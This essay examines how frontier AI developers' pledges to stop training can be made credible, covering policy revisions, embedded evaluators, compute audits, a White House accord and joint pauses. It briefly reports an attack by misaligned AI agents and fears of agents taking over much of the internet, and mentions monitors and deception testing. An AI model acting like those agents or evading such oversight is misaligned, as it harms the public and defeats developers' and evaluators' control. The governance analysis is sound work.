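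Some of these changes have good explanations, and Anthropic tightened other rules. In October 2024, for example, it added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research. But the timing of two changes is uncomfortable. Anthropic doubled the interval between rounds of tests after completing one round three days late, a delay it admits in its log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). It also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month that it first applied ASL-3 safeguards to its models.

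On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but that it was increasingly hard to be confident of this. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the pause pledge.

Anthropic gave three connected reasons. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. For instance, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for higher levels. A report by the research organisation RAND described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

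An executive told TIME that unilateral promises made little sense while competitors raced ahead, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member compared the old approach to tying oneself to the mast.

Anthropic's original announcement supports Mowshowitz's complaint, which applies here, that the company replaced hard barriers with its own arguments. In 2023 Anthropic already expected that ASL-4 might depend on unsolved research problems. A promise to pause until safeguards exist is most useful when they turn out to be hard to build, so that difficulty is a poor reason for dropping it. Anthropic had also anticipated competition. A footnote in the October 2024 version allowed it to lower its requirements if a rival passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged in February that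 the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it could have kept the pledge and relied on that exception.

Anthropic's later behaviour makes the change look less cynical. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, and in November it announced a delay to its next frontier model that its policy had not clearly required. Amodei said he might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The delay also weakens the claim that no company can slow down alone, though only for a period of six weeks. But Anthropic was free not to delay, and a less cautious chief executive could choose not to.

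### Exceptions at OpenAI and Google

The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes an exception for when rivals are careless, written before OpenAI needed it. An exception with published conditions is better than an improvised one because outsiders can check whether the company has met them. The exception's weakness is that OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions.

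The same revision cut the number of risk levels from four to two and removed an explicit category for unknown dangers, according to the blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Another critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical abilities. Sixteen months later, Astra approached that level. Leaving a rule unfinished has much the same effect as rewriting it at the last moment, because the company decides what the rule requires when it already has a valuable model at stake.

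On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, which Constantin reports no longer fitted the systems it was building. It was reasonable to revise the rules after a break-in had exposed their gaps. The rewrite could have been an attempt to escape the Critical threshold, but on 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the existing framework, with the stronger safeguards that this rating required.

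In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, Google published a list of AI uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the list in February 2025. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, pointed to global competition and argued that democracies should lead in AI. Google still promises to weigh benefits against risks and to respect international law and human rights. Employees can no longer cite a rule against weapons projects, though they can still argue that a project would do more harm than good.

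### Telling learning from retreat

Companies should revise their rules, because a threshold written in 2023 may be wrong about the models of 2026. Four questions help to separate learning from retreat:

- Does the company have evidence it lacked when it wrote the rule?
- Has it made anything stricter, or only loosened the rule that was about to bind?
- Can the new rule still force the company to stop?
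- Does the old rule still apply to projects already under way?

OpenAI's conduct in August does well on the first and last questions, but the answers to the others depend on the text of the new framework. Anthropic's February change has a mixed record. Anthropic had discovered a real ambiguity in its thresholds, and the new Risk Reports and outside reviews gave the public more information. But Anthropic weakened its pledge, because the new policy can force a delay only in narrow circumstances. Google justified its change by citing a different view of world politics, not new evidence about the dangers of AI weapons, and nothing it kept substitutes for an outright ban.

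Anthropic also publishes safety goals that it grades but does not treat as binding. Under its policy, the company will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it missed it, which is a sensible standard. One goal was to build, by January 2027, an internal system that matched its outside testers at finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters. Anthropic finished three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Such goals can speed up safety work, but missing one does not stop a training run.

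Notice periods would make it harder for a company to retreat from its commitments at a convenient moment. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic may publish a change on the day it takes effect. After version 3.0 took effect on 24 February, readers found two unclear passages. One set a threshold at doubling the pace of AI progress, which could have meant doubling the growth in models' abilities or only doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic corrected both passages on 2 April. With ninety days' notice, version 3.0 would have taken effect on 25 May, and readers could have found the problems while the old rule still applied.

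Delaying a rule change is a drawback when the rule needs tightening. A developer that knows a stricter rule is coming might also start a run early to avoid it. Tighter rules should therefore take effect at once, while looser ones should wait and not apply to any run the developer has already planned. Companies and outsiders will often disagree about whether a change tightens or loosens a rule, since replacing a fixed threshold with a detailed argument can be presented as either. The review body should decide, and it should delay any change it cannot classify.

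## Making a decision to stop credible to outsiders

Notice periods make a rule harder to loosen, but outsiders also need to know whether the developer is following it. Training happens in data centres they can't enter, so if a developer announces that it has stopped a run and quietly restarts it a week later, the public may never find out. Developers usually make such promises only to themselves, and even a sincere one may change its mind when a rival launches something better.

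A promise to stop is *credible* if people have good reason to expect the developer to keep it even when that goes against its interests. Outsiders must be able to see when the developer breaks the promise, the developer must lose something by breaking it, and the developer must not be able to rewrite it alone. No single instrument meets all three conditions well.

| Instrument | Can outsiders observe a breach? | What does a breach cost? | Who can rewrite it? |
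|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, if they may publish | Bad publicity | The developer, unless a law or contract guarantees access |
| Periodic audits | Only when the auditor visits | Bad publicity, or more if a contract depends on the result | The developer, unless the law requires audits |
| Whistleblower protection | Only if somebody speaks up | Whatever the complaint leads to | Legislators |
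| Records of computing use | Yes, if the list of chips is complete | Nothing by itself | Whoever keeps the records |
| Liability for false statements | Often only after a court case | Damages or a fine | Legislators |
| Company charter | Rarely | A lawsuit, if someone has the right to bring one | Shareholders with enough votes |
| Agreement with an attorney general | If the official asks | A court order | The developer and the official together |
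| Law | If it requires reports or inspections | Fines, or an order to stop | Legislators |

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers used to see a model only shortly before its release, too late to influence the decision to train it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives other reasons for earlier access. Some of the worst dangers may arise while staff use a model internally, and many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour and was preparing to become an *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor who works within a developer with access close to an employee's, so it stood to benefit from this conclusion. But the Hugging Face break-in supports the conclusion, because that attack happened during development and no test of a finished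 model could have caught it.

Anthropic began giving a team from METR this kind of access in October 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. They are well placed to check a decision to stop, because they could look up when a run was due to start, ask the engineers what they are doing instead, and see whether the job is running.

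Outside evaluators may also publish their conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but EconoTimes adds that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Redaction is less dangerous than a veto because it removes details but leaves the conclusion. Those details can still be important, and readers of METR's November assessment found most of the best evidence missing. A report on a stop should need few redactions, because saying that a training run has not started reveals no technical secrets.

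Gyges (2026), the arrangement's harshest critic, wrote *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* a month before the team moved in, and answered "No". Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close to the people it checks. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Above all, Gyges points out that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

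METR's record partly addresses the concern that evaluators may be captured. Its reviewers called Anthropic's risk report inadequate for ruling out misalignment, which is not how captured evaluators usually write. But evaluators also need authority, which a critical report doesn't give them. Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank, unlike an AI company, can't send its supervisors home. Even supervisors with legal power may not use it. The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that supervisors had identified problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

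OpenAI has not gone as far. Altman pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo and the interpretability company Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling a different, weaker commitment and did not mention the pledge. Within ten weeks, OpenAI had scaled back a promise that rested on its chief executive's word, at a time when keeping it would have required little sacrifice.

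Funding is another difficulty. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise, independence, and holding no equity in the company being evaluated. But according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), there is no settled way to fund this work, and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report it. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it may be reluctant to conclude that the AI it evaluates is dangerous. If an independent body distributed money from a levy on all large developers, evaluators would depend less on the companies they assess.

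### What an auditor can check

Cotra worries that talk of "auditing" is premature. Auditors need a standard, and none exists yet for the risk of losing control of a model. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on such tests.

This is a serious problem when certifying that a model is safe, but much less so when certifying that a run has stopped. An auditor doesn't need a theory of alignment to establish whether a particular job used any chips last week. Developers could therefore have their stops audited now, while researchers work out how to audit safety.

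For the harder task, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that evaluators start with the developer's own safety claims, try to verify or disprove them, and then report on them publicly. It also warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if companies give evaluators too few resources or ignore their findings. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has similarly argued that access must come with expertise and tests that others can repeat. Hugging Face is in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators.

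Auditors can use computing records to check that a developer has stopped a run. The example run of 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations needs about six weeks on 100,000 chips. A developer that secretly continued it on 1,000 of those chips would need more than eleven years, which is too slow to matter. To finish in about seven months, it would have to use 20,000 chips, a fifth of the total. An inspector who checked 21 chips at random would then have a 99% chance of finding at least one working on the run (1 − 0.8²¹).

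That holds only if the inspector has a complete list of chips and can tell what each one is doing. Cloud bills, chip purchases and electricity use can help expose a data centre missing from the list. Pretraining is fairly easy to recognise because thousands of chips constantly exchange data about one model. A reinforcement learning run looks more like ordinary use of a model, so the inspector would also have to read the job's code or logs.

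### Employees, investors and attorneys general

Employees can notice a breach that no inspector was looking for. In *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 proposal for joint stops, Alaga and Schuett suggest a whistleblower programme that would let staff tell an ethics board, an internal audit team or a regulator that their company had skipped its safety tests. Staff could use the same programme to report that a stopped training run had restarted.

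Legal protection for whistleblowers is narrow. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. An engineer who schedules jobs on the chips might be the first to notice that a stopped project has restarted, but may not qualify for protection. The restart may also be legal unless the company's published framework forbade it. A better law would protect anyone at a developer who reported that the company had broken a public commitment to stop.

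A developer also takes a legal risk if it lies. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions. Investors who lose money can sue for much more if they bought shares sold using a registration statement that contained an important falsehood. A developer that falsely told investors it had delayed a run would take a large financial risk.

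But this liability covers lies, not changes of mind. A company can truthfully announce a delay in November and truthfully announce its end in December. Any damages also go to shareholders, who may have wanted the run to go ahead. Liability works best when a developer must regularly sign precise factual statements, such as "no pretraining job above 10²⁵ operations ran between these dates".

To keep itself from reversing a decision to stop, a developer has to give somebody else a say. It could write into its charter that no large run may start without a review. But shareholders can usually amend a charter, and Anthropic's shareholders can even change the rules of its Long-Term Benefit Trust if enough of them agree. An agreement with an attorney general is harder to escape because the company needs the official's consent to alter it and the official can go to court. OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation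 set a precedent when Delaware's attorney general secured the safety committee's power to halt releases. One more sentence in such an agreement could extend that power to the start of training. However, an attorney general's office has few AI experts, and the next attorney general may not care about the agreement.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The executives were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the chief executives of five other companies: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chip maker NVIDIA, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop models, did not sign.

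The text fills one page, with the signatures on another. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment "during training and deployment", in areas such as hacking, biology and chemical threats, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
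- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The accord commits six competitors to outside assessment and covers training as well as release. The board committee would give directors a source of information besides their managers. But none of the four layers requires anyone to approve a training run before it starts or to stop one that goes wrong. "Remediating" a problem might mean halting a run or fixing the software while the run continues.

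The accord has no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements, though legislators may eventually turn its measures into law, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

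The accord therefore makes a breach somewhat easier to observe but does not make the consequences any worse. The auditors report to the company's board, and the text quoted in the press does not require them to publish their reports. Days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A government body could collect the audit reports and publish a list of companies that had failed to provide one, and even that would put more pressure on the signatories than they face now.

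### Amodei's proposals and OpenAI's

The fullest plan for turning such promises into law comes from Amodei, whose company it would bind. In his September essay, he argues for slowing down because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack showed what a large group of misaligned agents would do. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

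He proposes that every frontier company accept embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek similar limits with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to accept the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to align and protect their models, and that outsiders should confirm it. He does not mean halting training.

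In the November essay, Amodei turns this into five principles for American legislation. He wants developers to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. He also wants to set a speed limit to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI keeps building more capable AI, and to pace frontier development as a whole. The principle on embedded evaluators matters most for credibility, because a legal right of access would address Gyges' complaint that Anthropic can send METR away. The pacing principle would be the most relevant to decisions made before training, since Amodei wants the law to block the training of models whose abilities outpace their safety.

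A speed limit makes a developer wait before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on itself, and the wait proposed for law is 60 to 90 days. If a developer needed 60 days to build each model with the help of the last, it could produce about six generations a year with no wait, about five with a 14-day wait, and between two and three with a 90-day wait. The 14-day wait slows development only slightly, but it gives testers two weeks to find a dangerous fault before the developer uses the model to build its successor.

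The limit is fairly easy to monitor because a company's logs record who used which model. But engineers could easily get around it by using the previous model on the next project, or by using the new one for "general" programming that happens to include training software. A law would need to define the forbidden uses, and embedded evaluators would need to see the logs.

Amodei also wants a federal law to set a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas. A company that obeyed the law could still be sued for negligence. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, agrees on both points and adds that liability alone isn't enough, because courts act after the damage is done and a company that destroyed itself along with everyone else would pay nothing.

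OpenAI deserves credit for more than its evaluator agreements. Its plan for joint action by the leading developers addresses the competition that could push any developer to break a promise it made alone. OpenAI has also released data on its models' perplexity over time, which Mowshowitz calls an excellent sign. *Perplexity* is another way of expressing a model's loss. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. In the invented scaling-law forecast, perplexity would fall from about 8.5 to 6.2.

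If developers regularly published such figures for the same text, outsiders could see how fast pretraining was advancing, and the figures would level off during a real pause. Developers would still choose which models to include, so an evaluator would have to confirm that none was missing. Outsiders would also learn little from the figures about what RL adds.

### Pausing together

Employees of frontier developers published an open letter on pacing the frontier in July 2026, two months before Amodei's essay. In September, rival chief executives, including Altman, endorsed the idea. Few of the letter's signatories could stop a run themselves, but the events of November 2023 showed how much a developer depends on its staff, and a chief executive who restarts a run against a public promise might lose some of them. The executives have more direct power, but endorsing the idea requires no sacrifice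 until one of them has to give up a run.

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain, worked out how a joint pause might operate. Under their plan, developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, delays scheduled runs of similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and holds back related research. The other developers are told and do the same. During the pause, the first developer locks down the model, studies why it failed and tries to make it safer. Developers resume work when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

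If one developer's model fails a test, a joint pause can stop other developers before pretraining, although the first has already built its model. The others can then rely on the test result instead of a forecast, which partly solves the problem of judging a model that nobody has built.

The proposal has four versions.

| Version | What makes developers pause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | A developer can decide that its lead is worth the criticism |
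| Collective agreement | A promise to one another | It may break antitrust law, and nobody can be sure that the others have stopped |
| Shared auditor | One organisation tests several developers' models, and all of them pause if one fails | Every developer must trust the auditor with its secrets |
| Legal duty | The law requires tests and a pause | It takes time to pass and ends at the border |

Antitrust law is an obstacle because it forbids competitors from making agreements that restrain trade, and companies that agree to delay their products look a lot like a cartel limiting supply. A good motive may not protect them. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. Congress could exempt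 safety pauses, or an official could order one, so that the companies would be following an order rather than making a deal. Alaga and Schuett suggest that coordinating through a third party could avoid some of the concerns, because the companies would not have to negotiate with each other.

A shared auditor would also help with verification. Each company wants proof that its rivals have stopped, but none wants to show rivals its training logs. An auditor working inside all of them could publish a one-line weekly statement for each, confirming that the paused work was still paused. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so part of this arrangement already exists, but neither company has promised to pause because of a result at the other.

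The scheme gives a developer that is ahead a reason not to look for dangers that would stop it, while one that is behind might welcome a pause for everyone. It also makes false alarms more likely to stop everyone. If five developers each test a harmless model with a 5% false-alarm rate, there is a 23% chance that at least one false alarm will stop all five. Alaga and Schuett want a high threshold because a pause is so intrusive, though they admit that a threshold set too high would miss real dangers. The developer that found the problem could pause at once while an auditor repeats the failed test with fresh tasks before calling a general stop.

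In a survey of 51 experts, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous abilities. Agreeing on this principle is easier than deciding which abilities are dangerous enough to justify a pause.

### Objections to slowing down at home

A slowdown in one country may not give researchers enough time. Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment research, but he puts the American lead at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead. If they stop completely, they gain nine months before Chinese developers catch up. If they work at half speed, the lead lasts eighteen months, but they do nine months' work in that time, so they still gain only nine months.

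The objection is therefore right about a slowdown that relies on the lead alone. A developer gains more time if something also slows the rival. If export controls on chips halved the speed of Chinese progress, a complete stop could last eighteen months before Chinese developers caught up. They also learn from American models and research, so they may slow down somewhat when there is less to learn from. Even nine months is long enough to repair a network, test the monitors and study a worrying model, if the developer has decided in advance what to do.

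A more political version of the objection is that any delay helps China. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei answers with three bills meant to restrain China, known as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. The essays also call for talks with Beijing, which have made less progress. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the president turned down such cooperation in early October, although Amodei notes that the White House had taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is useful when a model escapes, but neither country could use it to verify that the other has stopped a run. For now, a long American slowdown would depend on export controls working, and a reviewer who isn't confident that they will work should approve only short delays.

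Critics also suspect that established companies want regulation because it keeps others out. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's advocacy has brought accusations of regulatory capture. The suspicion is reasonable, because the accord has its six signatories meet regularly to establish standards, and these large companies may well write standards that suit companies of their size.

The details of a rule matter more than who proposes it. A limit on the pace of the most capable models restricts the leading developer most and gives the others time to catch up. Rules that start at 10²⁶ training operations don't affect a start-up with a small model, and a few evaluators cost little compared with a training run on 100,000 chips. Legislators should worry more about fixed costs that fall on small developers, such as a compulsory audit that only one or two large firms can perform. They should also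 keep companies from choosing their own standards.

### A design for a training review

The following design combines these pieces for a single developer, which could adopt most of them today through its charter, its cloud contracts and an agreement with an attorney general. A legislature could later require the same of every developer.

| Part | Proposal | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Planned computing above 10²⁶ operations, counting earlier training and synthetic data, or a forecast of dangerous abilities | Partly. Laws count operations but don't make developers wait for approval |
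| Members | The developer's safety officer and four outsiders, who serve single five-year terms and hold no shares. A body outside management appoints them | Partly. Ethics boards have outside members, and Anthropic's Trust chooses directors. No frontier developer is known to have such a panel for training |
| Evidence | A safety case with forecast ranges and tripwires, security test results, and the original training schedule. Embedded evaluators check all of it against the company's records | Partly. METR has checked risk reports on existing models |
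| Decision | Members write down their own estimates, then vote. Approval takes four votes of five, and the developer has the burden of proof | Not for AI training. Ethics boards place the burden on applicants |
| Powers | No chips beyond those for trial runs without a signed approval. The panel can halt a run that passes a tripwire | Not for AI training. A Swedish launch site imposed a similar condition on a balloon flight |
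| Publication | The vote, reasons and dissent within two weeks, and a monthly statement from the evaluators that a stopped run is still stopped | Partly. METR publishes its reviews, but not votes on training runs |
| Appeal | A separate panel of three can send a decision back | Not for AI training |
| Rule changes | Ninety days' notice for any loosening, which never applies to a run already planned | No developer has announced this |

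The timetable below is for a run planned to start on 1 June.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer files its plan, safety case, schedule and chip bookings |
| 1 March to 12 April | Evaluators check the forecasts. Outside testers try to steal the weights of an existing model |
| 19 April | Members submit their estimates, meet and vote |
| 3 May | The panel publishes its decision |
| 17 May | Last day to appeal |
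| 31 May | The appeal panel decides |
| 1 June | If the approval stands, the chips become available |
| During the run | Evaluators test the model at five set points and compare the results with the tripwires |
| After the run | Nobody uses the model to build its successor until the waiting period ends |

Three months is a long time in this industry, but the developer would spend much of it planning anyway. A team that files early enough loses no time, though the first run under the system would probably start late. The developer should not announce a release date before the vote, and should decide in advance how it will use the chips if the panel votes no. The panel votes again if the plan changes in a way listed on a written checklist, such as more computing power or new training in hacking.

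The embedded evaluators give evidence but have no vote, because if they voted, they would have to check the results of their own decision. A tester should occasionally send the panel an invented plan with a serious flaw to see whether the members notice it.

Control of the chips is the hardest power to establish. A cloud provider could refuse to release them without the panel's signature, but a developer with its own data centres could start a run without it. In that case, the evaluators should have access to the scheduling records, and starting a run without authorisation should breach the agreement with the attorney general, who could ask a court to stop it.

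Both refusals and approvals need to be open to appeal. A developer could appeal a refusal if the panel had ignored evidence or broken its own rules, and the run would stay stopped during the appeal. A dissenting member or an evaluator could appeal an approval, but only once for each plan, so that one person couldn't block a run forever. The appeal panel could order a new vote but not approve a run itself. Under a similar rule for American ethics boards, a university's officials may block a study that its board has approved but may not approve one that the board has refused. Directors of an AI company should likewise be able to block an approved run but not overturn a refusal.

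A developer that finds this too much to accept at once could begin with a trial. The panel would review the next large run on the full timetable and publish its vote before training started, but management would keep the final decision. If management went against the vote, it would have to publish its reasons and the names of the people who decided.
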